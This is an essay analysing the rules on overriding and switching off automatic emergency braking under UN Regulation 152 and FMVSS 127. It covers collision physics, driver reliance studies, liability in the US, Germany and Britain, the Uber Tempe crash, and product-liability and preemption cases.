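NHTSA probably didn't mean to ban accelerator overrides. The part of its preamble on deactivation deals with switches and automatic shut-offs, and describes the ban as covering a manual control "whose sole functionality is the deactivation of the AEB system", whereas an accelerator has another function. A car that stops braking when the driver presses the accelerator can also still pass the tests with a vehicle ahead, because the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning unless cruise control is on. Manufacturers can therefore probably offer an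 override in the United States, but FMVSS 127 doesn't require them to.

### Switching the system off

The two standards differ more sharply on off switches.

| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch for the driver | Optional; needs at least two deliberate actions and can't work above 10 km/h | Forbidden, except in vehicles that a law enforcement agency owns |
| Automatic shut-off | Allowed in situations that the manufacturer lists, such as off-road use or a car wash | Allowed in tow mode, in low-range four-wheel drive, or when another vehicle system would interfere with AEB |
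| Return to normal | At each start; after an automatic shut-off, as soon as its cause has gone | At each start, except in low-range four-wheel drive that the driver selected before the restart |
| Notice to the driver | Constant warning light | Warning light |

Several manufacturers and suppliers had asked NHTSA to copy the UN rules. The Automotive Safety Council called AEB an "assist function" that drivers should be able to turn off because they have the main responsibility for driving. NHTSA rejected the description and added that it wouldn't justify an off switch even if it were true. The second point is stronger, because AEB does assist the driver, but it also benefits pedestrians, who have no say in whether the driver turns it off.

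Honda and the National Automobile Dealers Association warned that banning the off switch could lead to many more false activations. The dealers also cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. NHTSA acknowledged that false activations cause complaints, but considered them an engineering problem that manufacturers should fix. MEMA, a suppliers' association, noted that drivers of many existing cars can switch AEB off where an object or structure predictably triggers it. Under FMVSS 127, a driver whose car repeatedly brakes for the same gantry will have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the fault.

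The exceptions cover cases where automatic braking could be dangerous or get in the way. Police officers sometimes hit a suspect's car deliberately to disable it, or drive in close formation when escorting someone. A car towing a trailer without brakes may jackknife in an emergency stop. A snowplough can block the sensors, and NHTSA expects manufacturers to make AEB shut off automatically when that happens.

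The exception for interference from other systems may give drivers another way to turn off AEB. Many cars have a button that turns off electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that drivers who wanted to turn off AEB might use that button and lose both protections. NHTSA replied that each manufacturer decides whether the button also turns off AEB, and that AEB comes back on at the next start. Regulation 152 also allows AEB to be turned off along with stability control, but requires at least two deliberate actions. UNECE's *UN R152* (2026), a proposed supplement, would amend that clause again.

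Owners may also be able to disable the system themselves. The federal ban on making safety equipment inoperative applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses. NHTSA notes that emergency services may modify vehicles they own, and the same reasoning seems to apply to private owners.

The UN conditions prevent a driver from switching AEB off in annoyance while driving at speed, but a determined driver can still switch it off every morning. FMVSS 127 protects pedestrians better from that driver. However, a driver who can't switch AEB off has a greater need for a way to cancel a false activation, and FMVSS 127 doesn't guarantee one.

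### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, usually called the Vienna Convention, assumes that a human controls every vehicle. According to OICA's *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a proposal from the international association of carmakers, the rule that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle" led people to question whether modern driver assistance was compatible with the convention. A car that brakes without the driver seems to break this rule, at least briefly.

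An amendment that took effect in 2016 resolved most of the doubt by adding paragraph 5bis to Article 8. A system that influences how a vehicle is driven now counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international vehicle regulations, such as Regulation 152, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

The "or" in that second route makes it lenient on manufacturers, because a system with an off switch but no override would qualify. An off switch is useless to a driver whose car is already braking unnecessarily, for example in response to a shadow. Regulation 152 protects that driver better because it always requires a means of interrupting the braking.

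A later amendment, Article 34 bis, allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, under certain conditions. United Nations treaty records date its proposal to January 2021 and its acceptance to January 2022. Under the definition in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), such a system must control the vehicle "on a sustained basis", which excludes AEB, much as SAE International's levels do. An explanatory note from the United Nations confirms that the article doesn't apply to the systems in paragraph 5bis, so a car with AEB still needs a driver.

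The United States isn't a party to the 1968 convention, but NHTSA makes a similar distinction. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency proposed to stop requiring hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. A vehicle that can drive itself but also has manual controls would still need a brake pedal, because a human might have to drive it.

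### Steering around the pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing still in the middle of its path, 0.7 seconds away. The automatic brakes come on and the driver swerves. To miss the pedestrian, the car must move about 1.2 metres sideways, which is half its 1.8-metre width plus 0.3 metres for the pedestrian.

Braking and steering share the grip of the tyres. If the tyres can change the car's speed or direction by 9 metres per second every second in total, a car braking at b has this much left for turning:

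√(9² − b²)

Braking at 5 m/s², the minimum that Regulation 152 requires the system to demand, leaves 7.5 m/s² of grip for steering, while braking at 9 m/s² leaves none. The table assumes that the driver swerves hard, at 6 m/s² if the tyres allow it.

| Braking during the swerve | Sideways movement on reaching the pedestrian | Speed at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because steering cancels it | 1.5 m | 50 km/h | Misses by 0.3 m |
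| 5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 35 km/h | Misses by 0.8 m |
| 9 m/s² | 0 m | 15 km/h | Hits the pedestrian |

The calculation treats the car as a point that can change direction instantly, so a real car would do worse in the first two rows. In the last row, anti-lock brakes would leave the driver some steering.

Moderate braking gives the best result because it delays the car's arrival, which gives the swerve more time to move the car sideways. This matters even more for a timid driver, who swerves at 4 m/s². Without braking, that swerve moves the car only 1.0 metre, so it hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. With braking at 5 m/s², the same swerve moves the car 1.35 metres and it just misses the pedestrian.

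Braking helps slightly less if the pedestrian keeps walking in the direction of the swerve. The slower car arrives about 0.12 seconds later, and in that time the pedestrian walks another 17 centimetres. In this example, that is less than the extra half metre that braking lets the car move sideways.

The driver in this scene is right to swerve and needs the car to leave enough grip for steering, but cancelling the braking altogether would be a mistake. A manufacturer could design the car to brake less hard when the driver steers and to stop braking only after some clearer action. Regulation 152 allows this because the manufacturer chooses which actions interrupt the braking.

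### Pressing the wrong pedal

In another version of the scene, the car starts braking at 9 m/s² when the pedestrian is 0.87 seconds away. If the driver doesn't intervene, it stops 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian. But the sudden braking startles the driver, who means to press the brake but stamps on the accelerator. By then the car has braked for 0.4 seconds and slowed to 37 km/h. If pressing the accelerator cancels the braking and the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 44 km/h.

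*Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), a presentation listed as France's, raised concerns about false activations at a UN working party in September 2025, after a fatal crash in Paris. The French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The industry body OICA replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. It added that the car in the Paris crash had been doing 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause. That is a fair point about the crash, but it doesn't address the hundreds of other reports.

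According to UNECE's *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*, a new group of experts first met in April 2026 and will investigate false activations. It plans to submit a revised regulation in September 2028.

Regulation 152 sets the right test: whether an action shows that the driver is aware of the emergency. Kick-down is a poor example, because a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake in a panic may well push it to the floor. Software could look for other signs, such as whether the driver's foot was steady on the accelerator before the braking began. If it was, and the driver then presses harder, the driver is probably objecting to the braking. A driver who lifts the foot at the warning and then stamps on the accelerator may have been aiming for the brake. Neither sign is reliable, and the software has only a few tenths of a second to judge.

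Drivers sometimes prevent automatic braking in serious crashes. The Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) covers fatal crashes from 2018 to 2023 involving cars with AEB. In 8 crashes, driver input prevented AEB from activating. Among the 75 crashes examined, AEB started to brake in only 2. These numbers can't show whether overrides do more harm than good, because records of fatal crashes leave out crashes that AEB prevented and false activations that a driver safely cancelled. Driver input could also include a swerve, a mistaken press or deliberate acceleration.

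### Whether the driver should have the last word

Drivers sometimes have information that the car lacks. They may recognise that an apparent obstacle is only a shadow, or see in the mirror that a lorry is too close to stop. They may also need to get off a level crossing or away from an attacker. Engineers cannot list every such exception in advance. It also seems unfair to tell people that they are responsible for driving while giving them no way to stop the car from doing something dangerous.

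One argument against letting drivers override automatic emergency braking (AEB) is that it is designed to step in when the driver has done too little and almost no time is left, which is when a startled driver's judgment is worst. The person hurt by a mistaken override is often a pedestrian, who never agreed to let the driver overrule the system.

The invented middle setting from earlier had 1,000 false activations and 95 warranted ones. If drivers cancel 20% of the false activations and mistakenly cancel 2% of the warranted ones, they cancel 200 false activations and about 2 warranted ones, so 99% of their overrides are correct.

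The override still does more harm than good. Cancelling 200 false activations prevents at most 200 units of harm, while cancelling warranted ones by mistake causes about 380, at 200 units per mistake. The override avoids net harm only if drivers mistakenly cancel no more than about 1 in 95 warranted activations.

With the cautious setting, which had only 100 false activations and 85 warranted ones, drivers could cancel only about 1 in 850 warranted activations before the override did more harm than good. The case for an override is therefore weaker when false activations are rarer, but stronger when they are unusually dangerous, as when a car starts to brake to a standstill on a motorway. A good design might make cancelling easier at motorway speeds than at town speeds, because pedestrians are rare on motorways and a needless stop there is dangerous.

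The calculation treats every override as fully effective, although some will come too late to change anything. It also leaves out the value people place on controlling their own car. A driver who fears being unable to override the brakes may refuse to buy or use the system. But the desire for control is a weak reason to let a panicked driver cancel a stop that would save somebody's life. Drivers should be able to cancel automatic braking, but only with an action they are unlikely to take by accident.

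### Relying on the system

Drivers can also give up control by paying less attention because they expect the car to brake. The evidence for this is stronger for Level 2 systems than for AEB, plausibly because drivers constantly see a Level 2 system working, whereas AEB does nothing noticeable on almost every journey.

In a trial reported by IIHS in 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month. Half of them drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Ten drivers is a small sample, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be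 watching the road, but the change over the month suggests that drivers were learning to rely on the system.

In another IIHS study, 40 drivers were 24% more likely to speed on limited-access highways when adaptive cruise control or lane centring was on. This may be partly because people tend to switch on cruise control when the road is clear.

Results for warnings are milder. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test* (Sayer and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial in which 108 drivers borrowed cars that warned them of several kinds of crash, including forward collisions, but didn't brake. Each driver had the car for 40 days, with the warnings off for the first 12. Once the warnings were on, the share of time that drivers spent within one second of the vehicle ahead rose from 21% to 24%. The researchers found no increase in secondary activities such as eating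 or talking on the phone. Drivers may have relied on the car to watch the gap, but the effect was small. The trial can't show how people behave when they know the car will also brake.

Crash records offer a rough check on reliance on AEB because they include any harm from drivers paying less attention. In the PARTS data, cars with AEB had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without it, so reliance may have reduced the benefit but can't have cancelled it out. The benefit was larger in newer models, although better technology could hide growing reliance on it.

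With pedestrians, a smaller increase in drivers' reliance on AEB would cancel its benefit. Suppose that AEB would prevent 30% of pedestrian crashes if people drove exactly as before. The benefit would disappear if drivers became so inattentive that dangerous encounters rose by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If AEB would prevent only 10% of crashes, a rise of about 11% would cancel the benefit.

Cicchino found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on unlit roads at night for the cars with automatic braking in her study. A driver who paid less attention there because the car had braked well in daylight would have become more dangerous, with no benefit from the system to offset the added risk.

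## When the driver is liable

A driver who stops watching the road because the car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), and then hits a pedestrian, is normally liable for the injury. No form of driver assistance, from a warning chime to a Level 2 system that steers, relieves the driver of the duty to watch the road and brake in time. AEB is a backup for when the driver fails to do so. If AEB fails too, the pedestrian may also have a claim against the manufacturer, but that does not excuse the driver's failure.

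A driver has the same duties on the road whatever the system is called, even if the driver believes the name. Tesla has renamed its "Full Self-Driving" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Salisbury reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (2026) that Germany's transport minister had called the old name "misleading", and that the ministry argued the system supports the driver without taking over the full driving task.

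Drivers must take reasonable care, but they don't have to avoid every collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² still hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. If 50 km/h was a reasonable speed for that street, the driver did nothing wrong. But at 40 km/h the same driver would have stopped with more than 5 metres to spare, so the pedestrian's lawyer will probably argue that a careful driver would have slowed down beside the parked cars.

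### Faults in using the system

Ignoring a collision warning is negligent only if a reasonable driver would have had time to respond. In AAA's night tests, the Honda Accord's warnings came too late for almost any driver to do so. A driver who gets such a late warning may still be liable for not having seen the pedestrian earlier. An earlier warning is worse for the driver, because the car's records may show that the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and that the driver never pressed the brake.

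A driver who stops watching the road because they rely on AEB to brake is negligent. Volvo Cars tells owners in its manual not to treat the function as an excuse to change how they drive. The injured person doesn't have to prove what the driver was relying on, only that the driver wasn't paying attention. Wyatt describes an early fatal crash in which a Tesla driver using a semi-autonomous system had seven seconds to avoid a lorry but did not. Wyatt, who writes from the defence side, expects arguments about the driver's fault to continue at Levels 2 and 3. That is clearly right for Level 2, but less clearly so for Level 3, where the driver may stop watching until the system signals them to take over.

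A driver who switches AEB off is harder to call negligent where regulations allow an off switch. An injured claimant would also have to prove that AEB would probably have prevented the injury or made it less serious. Crash statistics alone can't establish this. If pedestrian AEB prevents 9% or even 27% of crashes, most crashes would still happen with it on, so the claimant needs a reconstruction of the particular crash.

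Losing insurance cover may be a more immediate problem for the driver. An Austrian policy clause, versich.at's *KFZ-HAFTPFLICHT*, gives a 5% discount on liability cover on condition that AEB is active whenever the car is driven. If AEB is missing or switched off at the time of a crash, the insurer may be released from its duty to pay, within limits set by Austrian insurance law, even if the driver was not negligent.

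It is easier to show that the driver caused the injury when the driver overrode automatic braking that was correct. In the earlier example of the wrong pedal, the car would have stopped short of the pedestrian if the driver hadn't pressed the accelerator. American and British courts make some allowance for people who react badly in a sudden emergency. That could help a startled driver, but usually not one whose own inattention caused the emergency.

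Poor maintenance can also make a driver liable. If a camera is misaligned by one degree, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears about half a metre from their true position, which may put them outside the car's predicted path. Heavy Duty Trucking reports a crash investigator's view that truck fleets must keep these systems calibrated and working, while drivers remain responsible for driving safely. A private owner can't measure a camera's alignment, but can clean the windscreen, respond to a fault light and have the camera recalibrated when a repairer says it is necessary. If the repairer made the mistake, the claim may be against the repairer instead. In *Lommatzsch v. Tesla*, a driver whose car hit stopped traffic sued both Tesla and a service centre that had replaced a sensor.

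### Three systems of liability

In the United States, an injured pedestrian who sues the driver generally has to prove negligence. Most states reduce the compensation if the pedestrian was also at fault, and a few deny it entirely in at least some of these cases. Great Britain also relies on negligence and reduces compensation for the victim's own fault.

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car, usually the owner, is strictly liable for injury or damage caused by its operation, up to a statutory limit. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. The keeper's liability applies at every level of automation. Under section 18, the driver is also liable unless they prove that they were not at fault.

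The difference matters when a careful driver can't stop in time and AEB does nothing. In the example at 50 km/h, if the speed was reasonable, a pedestrian in the US or Britain has no good claim against the driver. In Germany, the driver can escape liability by proving reasonable care, but the keeper still has to pay, though the pedestrian's own carelessness may reduce the amount. Since the driver and the keeper are often the same person and have the same insurer, the driver's defence may make little difference.

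### Hit from behind after a false activation

Suppose a car doing 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² because its software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. A gap of 21 metres would have been just enough to avoid the collision.

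There seems to be no published judgment that divides fault for such a crash between the two drivers and the manufacturer. The closest guidance comes from cases in which a person braked without good reason.

German courts usually start by assuming that the driver behind is at fault. *Urlaubszeit ist Autozeit* (2023), a press release from Cologne's regional court (Landgericht Köln), confirms that principle for an ordinary rear-end crash. According to *Grenzen des Anscheinsbeweises bei Auffahrunfall* (2022), a ruling by Munich's higher regional court (OLG München), a court may infer that this driver was too close, inattentive or too fast for the conditions. The inference can fail if the car in front had just changed lanes.

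The driver in front also has a duty not to brake hard without a compelling reason. In *Verkehrsunfall nach Vollbremsung zum Schutz eines Fuchses* (2022), the local court AG Pfaffenhofen held that the braking must protect something at least as valuable as what a rear-end crash would endanger. Saving a fox did not meet that test, so braking for a shadow certainly would not meet it either.

When a driver brakes needlessly and is hit from behind, their share of liability depends on the circumstances. Amtsgericht München's *Grundlos gebremst* (2015) describes a woman who braked hard at a junction because she thought she had taken a wrong turn. Munich's local court held her 30% liable and the driver who hit her 70%. Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Plötzliche Vollbremsung ohne Grund führt zu hoher Haftung* (2024) reports a Hamburg case in which the driver in front had to bear 70% after overtaking a lorry,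 pulling in and braking hard without a compelling reason. A false activation of automatic braking in steady traffic looks more like the Munich case.

A Scottish court went further in *O'Donnell v Smith* and held the braking driver liable. Lindsays' *Rear end collisions* recounts that she was doing about 50 mph when she saw three motorcyclists in her mirror, became "apprehensive" and made an emergency stop. The nearest rider, 50 to 60 metres behind, couldn't avoid her and broke his wrist and knee. The court found that she had no reason to brake and that her negligence had caused the crash, and it awarded him £47,000.

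New York presumes that a driver who hits a car from behind was negligent. In a case summarised by the New York Appellate Digest (2026), the rear driver said the car in front had stopped suddenly although nothing ahead of it was slowing. The court held that this didn't rebut the presumption, though such a claim may allow a trial on whether the front driver was partly at fault. In *Correa v. Cannon* (2025), an appeal court overturned a ruling holding the rear driver liable without a trial after an unexplained stop on an expressway. Lewis Brisbois' *New York Team Secures Reversal of Summary Judgment in Rear End Accident*, written by the firm that won the appeal, explains that drivers in such conditions can generally expect traffic to keep moving.

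In a false activation, the driver in front didn't choose to brake, so the reasoning in these cases only partly applies. That driver could still be at fault for not cancelling the braking. From 50 km/h the car stops in about 1.7 seconds, which leaves a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react almost no time to intervene. From 120 km/h it takes about 4.2 seconds to stop, and after 1.5 seconds it is still doing 77 km/h. A driver who doesn't press the accelerator is therefore easier to blame on a motorway, provided they knew that pressing it would cancel the braking. A driver who knew that the car kept braking for the same gantry, and never had the car checked, would also be easier to blame.

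In Germany, the keeper of the front car would probably pay a share even if the driver did nothing wrong. Section 17 of the Road Traffic Act divides the loss between keepers mainly according to how far each vehicle caused it. A keeper can escape liability by proving the crash was unavoidable, but not if it resulted from a defect in the car or a failure of its equipment. The keeper might argue that the system worked as designed, but a court may still treat braking for a shadow as a failure.

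The table applies these general rules to a false activation.

| Possible payer | United States | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following driver | Liable if negligent; New York presumes it | Liable unless they prove they were not at fault | Liable if negligent |
| Driver in front | Liable only if careless, for example by ignoring a known fault | Liable unless they prove they were not at fault | Liable only if careless |
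| Keeper of the front car | Usually not liable without somebody's negligence | Probably liable for a share without fault | Usually not liable without somebody's negligence |
| Manufacturer | Possible product liability | Possible product liability | Possible product liability |

The driver behind is therefore the most likely to pay in all three legal systems. If that driver kept a reasonable distance, an American or British court may find neither driver negligent, leaving only a claim against the manufacturer.

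### Great Britain's "user-in-charge"

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes an exception to the driver's responsibility when an authorised automated vehicle has its authorised self-driving feature engaged. The exception does not cover driver assistance. A person who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, primary responsibility passes to the company behind the authorised system, such as the manufacturer.

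The immunity ends if the vehicle signals for the person to take over and they haven't done so by the end of the transition period. It doesn't cover someone who tampers with the vehicle to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions. A defendant who relies on the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

A driver whose car has AEB is still controlling it, and AEB isn't an authorised self-driving feature, so the immunity can't apply. The same is true of a driver supervising a Level 2 system. The immunity also covers only criminal liability. For civil claims, the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, but this rule doesn't cover AEB either.

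In late 2026 this protection is not yet available, because nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government authorises a vehicle. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government expects to implement the Act fully, including the authorisation scheme, in the second half of 2027. The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September.

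Other parts of the Act have come into force sooner. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that since 1 January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software, and the law on fitting unsuitable parts has also covered software. Permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on Part 5. But the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. Restrictions on marketing ordinary driver assistance as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, under regulations described in Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

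### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her job was much like that of a driver supervising a Level 2 system, although Uber's system was not driver assistance.

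The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't prosecute, used the car's records to reconstruct what Uber's software did. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
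| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling in the lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling in the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling in the left lane |
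| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still about 74 metres away, and braking at less than 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software instead planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

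Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s² per second. Under those limits the car needed about 40 metres to stop, but only about 22 remained. When a situation called for more braking than the limits allowed, the software delayed all braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. In the preceding 18 months, other vehicles had hit its test cars from behind 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking was the reason.

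After the one-second delay, the software would brake to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It gave no alert when the delay began, so the operator heard nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut this to roughly 25 km/h, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond.

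The XC90 also had Volvo's forward collision warning and AEB, but these switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and AEB started 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian function.

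The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, and looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

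The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The company later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

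In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from the local prosecutor, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Prosecutions of drivers using Level 2 systems

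Prosecutors have also charged ordinary drivers who were using Level 2 systems. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

In 2024, Pennsylvania police charged a driver with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, among other offences, after her car killed two men on a motorway in Philadelphia. She was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, at the time. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, but they still have to watch the road and be fit to drive.

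## When the manufacturer is liable

An injured person who sues the manufacturer usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, because product liability is strict in most American states. They must prove that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish between defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. In 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida applied all three categories to driver assistance when she decided which claims in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, could go to a jury (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*).

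A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item that makes it differ from the intended design. Examples include a camera mounted crooked at the factory and a corrupted copy of the braking software. A bug that every car shares is normally a design defect. The *Benavides* plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom dismissed that claim because they had no evidence that the car differed from what Tesla intended.

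The plaintiffs' idea depends on whether the "intended" design means the software's purpose or the code that the company approved. Every failure departs from the purpose, but almost none departs from the approved code. Bloom's approach is more sensible, because no detector is perfect and judging the software by its purpose would make every missed pedestrian proof of a defect.

Florida uses two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous.

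The risk-utility test closely resembles the calculation engineers make when they set a braking threshold. Suppose a car with the cautious setting from the earlier invented example hits a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's lawyer proposes the middle setting as the alternative. The middle setting is better only if a missed detection is more than 90 times as harmful as a false activation, so the two sides' experts would argue about that ratio and the error rates.

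The jury would see the injured pedestrian but not the people whose cars would have braked needlessly under the alternative. If the manufacturer then switched to the middle setting, someone hit from behind could sue over that choice. Two juries could find both settings defective, even though one setting must be at least as good as the other.

The consumer-expectation test avoids these calculations and spares claimants from having to propose better software, but many consumers have only a vague idea of what automatic emergency braking (AEB) can do. Florida law still protects manufacturers from hindsight by judging a design against the technology available when they made the product.

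The third kind of defect is an inadequate warning. A manufacturer might fail to tell drivers that its system rarely detects pedestrians in the dark. Under Florida law, manufacturers don't have to warn of obvious dangers, and a buyer's failure to read a warning usually defeats the claim, unless the manufacturer made the warning hard to find. Florida courts regularly let bystanders, such as pedestrians, sue over warnings that the user should have received, even though bystanders don't see the owner's manual.

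### The car had no automatic braking

If a car without AEB hits somebody, the injured person can argue that leaving it out was a design defect. In the United States, manufacturers have answered with preemption, the rule that federal law can bar a conflicting state-law claim. Two Arizona cases reached opposite conclusions on whether preemption applied.

In *Dashi v. Nissan* (2019), a driver who had missed her exit made an illegal U-turn on a one-way street. A 2008 Nissan Rogue swerved around a vehicle stopped behind her and hit her car, causing serious head injuries. She argued that the Rogue was defective because it had neither forward collision warning nor automatic braking.

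Arizona's court of appeals held that federal law preempted the plaintiff's claim against Nissan. In January 2017, NHTSA had refused to start work on a rule requiring AEB in all light vehicles. The court read this refusal as a deliberate policy of letting manufacturers choose among systems while the technology improved. A verdict against Nissan would have pressured manufacturers to fit AEB everywhere, since cars cross state lines.

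The court added that people could still sue Nissan if an AEB system it had installed didn't work. This gave manufacturers a perverse incentive to leave AEB out, because they risked such claims only if they installed it.

The second case began in 2015, when a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee ran into the back of Melissa Varela's stopped car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. AEB was standard on two versions of that model but optional on the one that hit them. The trial judge dismissed the claims as preempted, but the court of appeals revived them.

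In *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (Montgomery, 2022), the Arizona Supreme Court let the claims proceed because NHTSA's reasons for refusing the petition did not amount to a judgment that cars would be safer if manufacturers could leave AEB out. NHTSA expected ratings and voluntary commitments to achieve about as much as a rule, thought that making a rule could delay standard AEB by three years or more, and had more urgent work.

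The manufacturer, generally called Chrysler in the case, relied on passages in which NHTSA worried that a rule might hold back innovation. Montgomery replied that these passages described the background to the petition and weren't among the agency's reasons for refusing it. The distinction is rather fine, because the passages and the reasons appear in the same document. But Chrysler had to prove a conflict, and a lawsuit that encouraged manufacturers to fit AEB hardly conflicted with NHTSA's aim of getting it fitted quickly. Montgomery thought a verdict for Varela might even provide a "complementary shove" toward that goal.

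The court overruled *Dashi* but didn't decide whether the Jeep was defective. Varela's argument on that point was stronger than Dashi's, because Chrysler already sold the same model with AEB. The ruling binds only Arizona's courts, and other states' courts may interpret the federal record differently.

### Preemption once FMVSS 127 is binding

New cars will have to meet the federal AEB standard, FMVSS 127, from 2029, or from 2031 if NHTSA adopts its proposed delay. Two clauses of existing federal law affect lawsuits over cars that meet such standards. One forbids states to set a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, and the other provides that complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt anybody from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims.

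Even with the second clause, a lawsuit can be preempted if it would obstruct a federal purpose, as the US Supreme Court decided in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Geier's car had no driver's airbag, and the standard at the time let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic belts and other devices. The Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices because it believed this would best promote safety. A verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that purpose, so federal law barred the claim. Montgomery explains how the Court has applied this idea.

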